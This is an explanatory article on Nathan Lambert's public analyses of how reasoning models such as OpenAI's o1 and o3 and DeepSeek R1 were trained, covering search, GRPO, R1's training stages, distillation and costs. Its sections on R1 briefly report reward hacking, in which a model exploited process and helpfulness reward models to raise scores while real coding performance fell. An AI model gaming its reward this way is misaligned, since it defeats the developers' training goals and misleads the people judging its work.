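# Nathan Lambert's analysis of reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek R1

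## Lambert, and how he explained o1 and o3 before R1

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and previewed a stronger successor, o3, that December. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a report on its training. Until then, researchers outside OpenAI had little evidence beyond test scores, prices and a few sample transcripts, and they disagreed about how o1 worked. Nathan Lambert tried to work out the answer in public and changed his mind partway through.

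Lambert came to AI from electrical engineering, finished a PhD at Berkeley in 2022 and joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in October 2023. There he led post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into something that follows instructions, for the Olmo models. He also co-wrote Tülu 3, an open post-training project from autumn 2024 whose paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". He published nearly everything discussed below in his newsletter, Interconnects. He also announced there that he was leaving Ai2, in *Farewell Ai2*, which Play Podcasts lists under 2 June 2026, and he now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open AI research. He had never worked on o1, but he had run a small version of the training he was trying to infer, after what he later called a tip from someone at an industry lab.

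### The terms, with one small example

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A base model has learned only to predict the next token. Developers can then train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They can also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

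In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert illustrates RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with the question "What is the sum of all the prime numbers below 20?" The model writes out its working, adding 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 one at a time, and gets 77. A short program extracts the final number and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, shifts the model towards the correct ones, and repeats the questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. No such program could grade an explanation of opportunity cost, so for questions like that developers usually train a second model on human preferences and use its scores as the reward.

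The working is the chain of thought. Suppose the model makes a mistake halfway through and writes 28 + 13 = 43, so its final answer is 79. An outcome reward depends only on that answer, so the whole attempt gets zero. A process reward model scores every line, so it can give the first four additions high scores and the fifth a low one. Tree search uses such scores while the model is answering. When the model reaches 28, it writes several versions of the next line and continues from the highest-scoring one. Consensus@N is a cruder way to use more computation, in which the model works through the whole problem N times and the most common answer is chosen.

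### September 2024: a model that searches

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The post credits a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but does not describe the rewards. Its best-known figure is a pair of plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. Accuracy rises with the computation used in training in one plot, and with the computation used while answering, known as test-time compute, in the other. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons, but published a few samples.

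Lambert concluded from this, in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, that o1 was searching as it answered. He proposed that the model wrote several candidates for each reasoning step and rated them when it reached a marker for the end of the step, using one network for both. The number of candidates was fixed for customers, but OpenAI could raise it for its own tests. He thought OpenAI's training combined process rewards for the steps with a reward for the right final answer, and probably a penalty for length.

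Lambert had three clues. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens, including hidden reasoning, for a model that he believed was no bigger than the older GPT-4o. He guessed that the computation was going into candidates that the user never saw. This is the weakest of the clues, because a company can charge whatever it chooses and o1 was the first product of its kind.

The test-time plot looked like better evidence. Drawing it apparently required a way to vary the amount of computation, and changing the number of candidates per step is an obvious one. Ordinary token-by-token generation did not seem to Lambert to offer such control.

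Lambert also inferred from the samples that something must be scoring the steps. The chains ramble, return to earlier steps and include checks on whether the last line was right. He thought this would be "quite odd" from an ordinary language model, which tends to stick with an error once it has made one.

People inside OpenAI had shared that last expectation. In Sequoia Capital's post-launch interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalls thinking he would never see a model of this type backtrack, because all it does is predict the next token. Then he found backtracking in the chains from an early training run. Brown says the team had discussed at length how to build in such behaviour, tried letting the model think for longer as a baseline, and found that backtracking and self-correction appeared "almost emergently". If so, the model had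 learned in training the backtracking that Lambert took for a trace of search.

Lambert's post also included evidence against his hypothesis. An OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", which Lambert reported but thought might not be the whole story. He also noted that ordinary serving infrastructure suits text that is only generated forward, and that charging by the token would be awkward if a separate scoring model made a varying number of calls. He reconciled his hypothesis with these objections by proposing that the scorer was part of the same model. He said he was not certain of all of it, and he expected an open copy of o1 to be harder to build than one of ChatGPT.

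### December 2024: one long chain

On 4 December Lambert argued the opposite, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). He was responding to a lecture in which Professor Sasha Rush listed four "suspects" for what lay behind o1: guessing and checking, process rewards, search in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero, and learning to correct mistakes. Lambert concluded that o1 could be explained without process rewards or search. On this account, o1 writes a single chain of thought from beginning to end. Search happens only in training, where RL tries out behaviours and strengthens those that lead to verified answers: correct numbers, code that passes its tests, and instructions followed exactly.

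The test-time plot was the obstacle. If nothing branches, what is the dial? Lambert's reply was that OpenAI could have drawn the plot without one:

1. Have the model answer every question in the test set many times, with no instruction about length.
2. Count the tokens in each answer. Chains differ in length by chance, even on the same question.
3. Sort the answers into bins by token count, with enough answers to each question for a fair comparison.
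4. Work out the share of correct answers in each bin, and plot the bins from the cheapest to the most expensive.

Suppose the model answers one question 100 times, and 20 of the 50 shorter answers are right, compared with 35 of the 50 longer ones. That gives two points, 40% and 70%, on a rising curve of accuracy against computation, even though nobody controlled how much computation the model used.

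The third step matters because hard questions tend to draw both long reasoning chains and wrong answers, so pooling all the questions may produce a falling curve. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, saw that pattern when it tested the public version of o3. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the answers that took longest were the most likely to be wrong. Lambert's procedure yields a rising line only if longer attempts do better than shorter attempts at the same question.

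OpenAI probably did not make the plot with Lambert's sorting procedure. Its announcement states that, unless otherwise noted, the o1 scores come from the "maximal test-time compute setting", which implies that OpenAI could adjust the compute directly. The plot's vertical axis is labelled pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, which rules out consensus voting as the source of the curve. But adjusting the compute does not require branching into several chains. Lambert himself mentioned a prompt that tells the model how long it may write. A developer can also cut the chain off at a limit, or block the marker that ends it so that the model keeps going. Lambert's sorting procedure is best read as a proof that the plot was compatible with a single chain, which was enough for his argument.

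Lambert's new account was also more complicated than its headline. He supposed that when a chain ended in a wrong answer, OpenAI had another language model find the error and write a better next step to continue from. He conceded that this was "in spirit very close to process rewards", and said in a footnote that real process rewards might have helped create early training examples. He offered no direct evidence for any of this.

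OpenAI had disclosed little more since September, but Lambert had seen phrases like "wait, let me check that" turn up in a Tülu 3 run left going too long. He added a better clue a few days after the post, in a NeurIPS talk that Interconnects (2025) published at New Year. OpenAI had just announced a service that let customers fine-tune its models by RL, and an employee had remarked that it used the same infrastructure as o1's training. Customers supplied questions and correct answers, and a grader rewarded the model for matching them. Lambert also told the audience that belief in tree search and process rewards rested mostly on earlier research literature and what people had expected advanced reasoning to look like.

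Lambert gave conflicting explanations of his mistake. In the December post he blamed September's error on taking OpenAI's communications at face value, but in the talk he advised taking OpenAI at face value. A reader commenting under the post correctly pointed out that OpenAI had plainly called o1 a model and that each printed sample read as one continuous line. Leaks about a project called Q* and Brown's reputation for work on search seem to have misled Lambert more than OpenAI's official statements did.

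### The o3 arithmetic

On 20 December, OpenAI previewed o3, which was harder to explain with the single-chain account. One of its headline results was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger setting appeared to cost thousands of dollars a puzzle, which suggested to many people that o3 was running a huge search.

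Lambert estimated o3's token use per puzzle the same day, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). He took the cost as about $5,000 a puzzle, which buys a little over 80 million tokens at o1's price of $60 per million. No model could write a single chain of that length. But if the 1,024 samples were separate attempts, each would be about 78,000 tokens, which is long but possible. Willison (2025) gives 100,000 tokens as the maximum for one response from o1-pro, a costlier version of o1. Lambert concluded that the cost did not imply any extra search.

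Lambert explained in a footnote that he had estimated the $5,000 by looking at ARC Prize's chart and rounding up. ARC Prize had not published a cost for the large setting, as Willison (2024) noted that day in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. ARC Prize said only that the large setting used about 172 times as much computation as the small one. It had also published token counts, which Lambert missed at first and added in an edit. Dividing the token counts gives a direct check.

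| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 33.5 million | about 55,800 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | about 55,700 |
| 400 public | 6 | 111 million | about 46,000 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 |

So the estimate of 78,000 was about 40% too high, and the error came from the chart reading. On the semi-private set, 57 million tokens per puzzle at $60 per million comes to $3,420. That is close to ARC Prize's first estimate of about $3,400, as reported in Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*.

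That match also shows what kind of number Lambert was working with. The dollar figures were token counts multiplied by o1's list price, so dividing by that price simply recovered the tokens. It could not reveal what o3 cost to run. Lambert nevertheless took the reported prices to fit a base model two to five times larger than before, and they cannot support that. (He had a separate reason for suspecting a larger model, the compute axes in OpenAI's livestream.)

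ARC Prize has since revised the cost twice. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, $600 per million tokens, which multiplied all the cost figures by ten and led to the headlines about $30,000 a puzzle. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million, and the semi-private figure became $4,560, which is close to Lambert's original $5,000 only by coincidence. The token counts did not change, so the length of a sample does not depend on any of these prices.

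The first two rows of the table are better evidence for his view than his own calculation was. In those rows, samples had the same average length whether o3 made 6 attempts or 1,024, as one would expect if each attempt were an independent run and the larger setting only made more of them. On the public puzzles, however, the average length halves at the larger setting, which used about 86 times as many tokens as the smaller one rather than 172 times. ARC Prize's post does not explain the difference.

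### Chollet's guess, and what OpenAI said

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI and wrote the ARC Prize post, interpreted the same results differently. He suggested, while calling it speculation, that o3 uses an evaluator model to guide a search over possible chains of thought at test time, perhaps somewhat as AlphaZero searches over moves. He thought this explained why a single puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens, because the search had to explore a great many paths and back out of some of them.

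Lambert called this misguided but understandable, and admitted he had made the same mistake. He was right about the token count, since a thousand attempts at 55,700 tokens each come to tens of millions without any guided search. Chollet's proposed evaluator is harder to dismiss. Some method had to turn 1,024 attempts into one answer, and Lambert inferred from reports about o1-pro that it was a majority vote. OpenAI certainly had an alternative. In its o1 announcement, voting over 64 samples raised the AIME score from 74% to 83%, while ranking 1,000 samples with "a learned scoring function" raised it to 93%. A model that ranks finished answers is also an evaluator, though it does much less than one that steers each step.

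The arithmetic also doesn't show how the tokens in a sample were produced. An average of 55,700 tokens might be one chain of that length, or a chain of about 14,000 tokens for which the model wrote four candidates at every step and discarded three, if the count included the discarded text. The second possibility is Lambert's own September hypothesis, and it is consistent with his December calculation. The calculation shows that o3 could have cost that much without search, so the cost doesn't prove that it used search. Lambert was right that there was "no evidence other than hearsay" for tree search in o3, but the case against it needed other evidence, because the calculation doesn't rule search out.

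It came mostly from OpenAI. Akkaya had described the o1 models in the Sequoia interview as "trained with RL to be able to think". In the o1 system card of 5 December, the day after Lambert's reversal, OpenAI (2024) used nearly the same wording, large-scale RL "to reason using chain of thought". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said when o3 appeared that the o-series were still "just" language models, and attributed o3's gains to more RL. The following April, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* described a further tenfold increase in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives the same factor of ten, based on a chart from the o3 livestream.

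These statements are short, and they come from a company that had commercial reasons to hide how its product worked. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) is more useful because it describes a case where OpenAI did build a larger system around a model. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI trained a version of o1 called o1-ioi and used it to generate 10,000 solutions for each part of each problem. Hand-written code then grouped the programs by their behaviour on test inputs, ranked them partly with a learned scorer, and chose 50 to submit. The system scored 213 points, while submitting 50 solutions picked at random would have scored 156 on average.

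With o3, OpenAI dropped nearly all of that. It sampled 1,024 solutions per problem, submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute, and scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On its own, o3 wrote a slow but reliable program and compared its output with that of the fast one, a check that engineers had previously built by hand. OpenAI said such strategies "emerged naturally from end-to-end RL". Choosing the longest attempts lends some support to the assumption behind Lambert's sorting procedure, that more thinking on a given problem goes with better answers. However, OpenAI gives no score for 50 randomly chosen o3 solutions for comparison.

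This is about as close as OpenAI has come to confirming the single-chain account. It covers only programming, and ARC Prize was not immediately persuaded. In April 2025, ARC Prize still thought the public o3 did too well for a standard chain of thought, and suggested "advanced sampling" as one possible reason. OpenAI had confirmed that this o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. OpenAI's descriptions also don't explain how it computed the rewards. Lambert's claim that o1 learned from outcomes alone, without scores for its steps, therefore remained a guess, even after DeepSeek's R1 report showed in January 2025 that outcome rewards were enough to train this kind of model.

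## His reading of the DeepSeek R1 report, checked against later disclosures

DeepSeek released R1, R1-Zero and a report on both, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, where o1 had scored 79.2%. Lambert published his account of the training on Interconnects the next day, in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). This time he had a report to work from, but he had to guess at some of what it left out. DeepSeek has since filled many of the gaps. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and DeepSeek added long appendices to the original report in January 2026.

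### The recipe

Everything starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran RL on it directly. A short template told the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of tags, and programs rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the format. R1-Zero became strong at mathematics but was awkward to use, because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Lambert treated it as a preliminary step that supplied examples for R1, and he expected most researchers to skip it. He divided R1's own training into four stages:

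1. Cold-start SFT. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long, tidied-up chains of thought. This gives the model a readable format. Lambert thought it also makes remarks like "wait, let me check my work" more likely to come up in the RL that follows.
2. RL on reasoning problems. The model practises on mathematics, code, science and logic questions with checkable answers until it stops improving. This stage builds most of the reasoning ability.
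3. Rejection sampling and SFT. DeepSeek had the stage-two model answer each question several times and kept the correct answers, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 general examples, such as writing and translation, to bring back abilities that the RL had neglected.
4. Mixed RL. The model practises on reasoning problems again, together with general requests that reward models score for helpfulness and harmlessness.

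The outline was accurate, but it is easy to miss that stage three starts again from V3-Base instead of continuing to train the stage-two model. DeepSeek used the stage-two model only as a source of examples, then fine-tuned V3-Base on all 800,000 examples.

DeepSeek also described two methods it had tried and dropped, the same two Lambert had argued about in 2024. Process reward models failed because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and because the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model. Tree search struggled because text has far more possible continuations than chess, and because it is hard to train a network to evaluate half-finished answers. DeepSeek added that its failures do not prove the methods unworkable.

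### How GRPO turns scores into learning

The usual RL algorithm for language models, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward a partly written answer will eventually earn. This value model is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

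advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A right answer counts for more when it is rarer, so if only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87.

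If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method therefore needs a base model that already gets hard questions right some of the time.

Two further terms keep the updates under control. For each answer, GRPO computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote it. It then maximises the average of

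min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × KL

Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good answer's probability further once ρ passes 1 + ε. In R1's first RL stage ε was 10, so this limit applied only to answers that had become more than 11 times as likely. The KL term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave this term a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

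Lambert guessed that DeepSeek chose GRPO mainly because it already had a mature implementation. DeepSeek gives other reasons in the appendices. A value model uses extra memory and computation, and its estimates are nearly impossible to get right when the model being trained may later retract what it has just written. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but came close after tuning. This mostly supports Lambert's broader point that many details of the RL algorithm are interchangeable, and that the reward and the data are what matter.

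### What was missing, and what DeepSeek supplied

Lambert named three gaps in the R1 report. DeepSeek did not describe its training data, which he called "absolutely crucial". It said it added the different rewards together, but not how large each one was. It also left out the infrastructure, the software that alternates between generating answers, checking them and updating the model.

The rewards are now fairly clear. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the accuracy and format rewards have equal weight. R1's training also included a reward for language consistency, which Lambert misread in the original report. He wrote that the model earned it if the language of the answer was "100% matching" that of the question. The report defined it as the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. For an English question,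 a 1,000-word chain with 900 English words scores 0.9. Under Lambert's version, that chain and one that was half Chinese would both score 0, so the reward would not steer GRPO toward the first.

Lambert was right that the language-consistency reward slightly reduces performance. DeepSeek tested it on a small model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed under control and the mathematics score barely changed, but the coding score fell slightly.

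The appendices also describe the data. The RL questions consist of 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 on fixing bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them. For general behaviour, it used 66,000 questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness. The stage-three set has 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code and 177,812 general ones.

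These figures do not quite fit the length of the R1-Zero run. Guo and colleagues report that it lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers, and went through the data 1.6 times. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the list contains only 88,000 on reasoning. DeepSeek has not explained the difference. It has also published only samples of its data, leaving others to meet Lambert's request for open datasets.

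DeepSeek now describes its infrastructure as a system with four parts: one generates answers, one runs the reward and reference models, one runs the rule-based checks, and one updates the model. Checking code is slow, so the system does it while other work continues. It also moves models out of GPU memory when a phase ends. Lambert had asked for this kind of description, though working code would be more useful to a small team.

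The later documents also revised what was known about two of the training runs. Lambert had read "1000s" of RL steps off the axis of a chart, compared with about 50 for the largest models his own team was then preparing. He also thought R1-Zero's curves were still rising when DeepSeek stopped. The full run produced about 5.3 million answers, and its published AIME score went from 71.0% in the January 2025 report to 77.9% in *Nature*. But the curves rose partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Both accuracy and average answer length jumped at that point.

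Guo and colleagues nevertheless attribute the growth in thinking time "only" to the model's own adaptation. That may hold for the long rise under the first limit, but it can't hold for the jump. They also report an "aha moment", in which the word "wait" suddenly became more common. The appendices place the largest spikes after step 8,000, close to the change of limit, so the two may be connected. (Whether RL creates such self-checking or finds it already in the base model is a separate question.)

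The other run was R1's final stage. Lambert described it as RL on a mixture of checkable problems and human preferences, and asked what the right balance was. But only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps included general requests and preference rewards. DeepSeek kept that part short because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn higher rewards without doing the task better. When DeepSeek trained longer with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming-contest problems fell.

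### Whether the cold start helped

Lambert wrote that DeepSeek had "made it clear" that the cold start improves the final model. DeepSeek did claim better performance than R1-Zero in the original report, but in the appendices it calls the motive "primarily product-driven", because users prefer reasoning that reads like first-person human thought. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's chains in a conversational style, DeepSeek used a language model to generate more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says that the vivid style mainly reflects its own design choices, so R1's conversational reasoning is poor evidence of what RL produces by itself.

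Guo and colleagues published scores for the model after each stage. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on V3-Base | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
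| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start SFT on V3-Base | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on V3-Base with 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Mixed RL | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 92.3 |

The four-stage pipeline improved very little on R1-Zero in mathematics. R1 scored 1.9 points higher on the AIME, or about half a question in a set of 30, and 9.3 points lower on the olympiad. The gains were in programming and especially in general use. The jump on Arena-Hard needs some caution, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on judgements it had collected with Arena-Hard's prompt format.

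Dev1 is V3-Base fine-tuned on a few thousand cold-start examples. V3-Base scored 15.6% on the AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, so the cold start raised its score a great deal with very little data. The 18.9-point gap between Dev1 and R1-Zero is not a loss caused by the cold start, because Dev1 was not trained from R1-Zero.

The stage scores also don't isolate the effect of the cold start. Dev2 had the cold start, but it also trained with the shorter answer limit throughout, and R1's two RL stages together used less than half the computing time of R1-Zero. An ablation would run the whole pipeline with and without the cold start, keep everything else the same, and compare the two final models. DeepSeek has not published one. Lambert's remark is plausible for a model that people have to use, but it is unproven for reasoning.

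### Distillation against RL on a smaller model

DeepSeek also asked whether a smaller model should learn to reason by its own RL or by imitating R1. It took Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained one copy by RL for more than 10,000 steps, as with R1-Zero. It fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples from stage three. The imitator won on every test:

| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
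|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek concluded that distillation works very well for small models, and that RL on them takes enormous computation and may still not match it. Lambert called this "more confusing than useful" in Interconnects' *RL backlog* in April 2025. A model trained only by RL explores freely and isn't designed to do well on benchmarks, whereas the distilled model had learned from polished text. He argued that a fair comparison would put the 32B model through all four stages of the R1 recipe, and thought the result would probably beat the distilled version.

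Lambert was right that the experiment compares a model trained with an unfinished recipe to one distilled from a model trained with the complete recipe. But scores for each training stage, published later, make his prediction doubtful for mathematics. On the full-size model, the complete recipe beat RL alone by 1.9 points on the AIME, while on the 32B model it would have to beat RL alone by more than 25 points to match distillation. His prediction is more plausible for programming. R1 beat R1-Zero by 15.9 points on LiveCodeBench, and distillation leads RL alone by 17.0 points on the 32B model.

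Lambert agreed with DeepSeek that RL is harder on small models, and suggested that large ones may retain more of the rare behaviours that RL can strengthen. The appendices add some support. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no real improvement on the AIME, and the answers became longer but repetitive.

### Whether DeepSeek copied o1

Soon after R1's release, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained it on outputs from OpenAI's models. In the same April post, Lambert argued against the strongest version of this charge, that DeepSeek had trained on o1's chains of thought. OpenAI hid those chains and banned people who tried to extract them, so DeepSeek would have had to break the protection reliably, on a large scale and in secret. He also argued that RL depends on a model learning from its own attempts, so copied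 chains would probably have made R1 harder to build, and he pointed to DeepSeek's training curves as evidence that the RL worked.

The strongest point in this case is that o1's reasoning chains were hidden. DeepSeek's own distillation results weaken the claim that copying would have been harder, because they show how far a model can get by imitating good reasoning. The training curves are more persuasive than that claim, since R1-Zero began at 15.6% on the AIME and improved over thousands of steps, which is not how a model would behave if it had already absorbed o1's reasoning.

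Lambert thought it "very likely" that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models somewhere in its recent models, for example when it first taught V3 to chat. DeepSeek's reply to the *Nature* referees addressed a narrower question. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that its researchers said R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages, including any AI-written text on them. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had not copied such examples, but he thought the recipe was good enough to work without them because other labs had had success with it.

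One experiment in DeepSeek's appendices addresses the web-page problem. DeepSeek applied about 10,000 steps of RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1's release. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So RL can improve reasoning in a model that has never seen o1's output. But 22.3% is too low to show much about how V3-Base reached R1's level.

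According to the online journal Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. If true, this supports Lambert's general suspicion that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs, but it does not show that DeepSeek obtained o1's hidden reasoning or used it for R1.

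### The $294,000 figure

DeepSeek first published R1's training cost with the *Nature* paper. It assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip:

| Item | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The subheading of the Scientific American article gave this figure, rounded up, as the price of making the model, although the article adds the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the base model. Willison gives the exact figures for V3, the base model, as 2,788,000 GPU hours and $5,576,000. The R1 work therefore added about 5% to the computing cost.

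Lambert had warned against such figures eleven days before R1 came out, in the Interconnects post *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He called it "deceptive" to price a model by the market rent of the chips for its final run. He estimated that the experiments behind V3's pretraining had used two to four times as much computation as DeepSeek reported for the model, and that DeepSeek's yearly costs were closer to $500 million. The yearly figure is rough because it rests on outside estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had, and it covers the whole company.

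The warning applies at least as well to R1. None of the three items in DeepSeek's table covers the failed runs on small models, the 32B experiment, or the work on process rewards and tree search. No one can cleanly separate R1's cost from V3's either, because DeepSeek used V3 to judge answers and supply examples for R1, and had already used earlier R1-series models to improve V3's reasoning. The $294,000 is a reasonable estimate of what a team that already has V3-Base, the data and a working recipe would spend on computing to repeat the final runs.

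## Experiments on why reasoning gets longer and where it carries over

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers in the right format, yet its answers grew longer and it corrected itself more often. Lambert had argued in December 2024 that such rewards would be enough. His own evidence, reported in Interconnects, was anecdotal. In the overlong Tülu 3 run, the model wrote "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought. Lambert gave no counts, and Tülu 3 had learned from many example answers before its RL began.

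In *Why reasoning models will generalize*, published on Interconnects on 28 January 2025, Lambert explained why longer text should help. Writing out the working lets a model do more computation before it answers. The model can also use intermediate results it has already written down when it generates the next token. In the example of the prime numbers, a model that has written down 28 only has to add 13. If longer working produces more right answers, rewarding right answers will favour it even if nobody asks for length.

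Lambert suggested in Interconnects in April 2025 that RL draws out rare behaviours learned in pretraining. This narrows the original claim, since outcome rewards would then be enough only for a model that already checks its work occasionally.

### Self-reflection before RL, and a bias towards length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for self-correction in models before any RL training. They gave six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, then searched the answers using both a list of telltale phrases and a second language model. Nearly all the models already showed some self-reflection. For example, one of V3-Base's answers includes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

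R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base and got most of the questions right that V3-Base had got wrong. But the reflection may not have caused the improvement. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero answers to each question that had prompted some reflection, and compared the answers that contained it with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. (Reflection could still have helped during training, by leading the model to try more approaches.)

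They also found a cause of longer answers that has nothing to do with better reasoning. Standard GRPO applies its update token by token and divides the total by the length of the answer. Suppose two wrong answers each earn a penalty of −1:

| Length of wrong answer | Penalty per token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 |
| 4,000 tokens | −0.00025 |

Training divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token of an answer four times as long is discouraged only a quarter as strongly, and the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Dividing the reward for right answers in the same way favours short ones.

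Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers got longer as the reward rose in both cases, but with GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this, and its wrong answers were much shorter at similar accuracy. The algorithm therefore causes some of the growth in length, though some of it also fits Lambert's explanation.

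It is unknown how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answers came from each of the two. Its right and wrong answers were both about eight times as long as V3-Base's. The bias should have shortened the right ones, so it probably doesn't explain all of the growth, although a model that learns to write long wrong answers could start writing long right ones too.

### Random rewards

In May 2025 Lambert co-authored a study that looked awkward for his own claim. If rewarding correct answers brings out reasoning, meaningless rewards should do nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Alibaba's model with extra mathematical training, on rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Lambert's post of 27 May, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning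 with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gives somewhat lower figures and a longer list:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +24.6 |
| Agreement with the majority of the model's answers | +23.2 |
| Correct answer, with a single training question | +21.4 |
| Incorrect answer | +21.2 |
| Answer in the required format | +19.8 |
| Chance | +15.8 |

Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse. According to Shao and colleagues, Qwen differed because it often wrote computer code to work through a problem, without running it. Code appeared in about 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards, and answers with code tended to be better.

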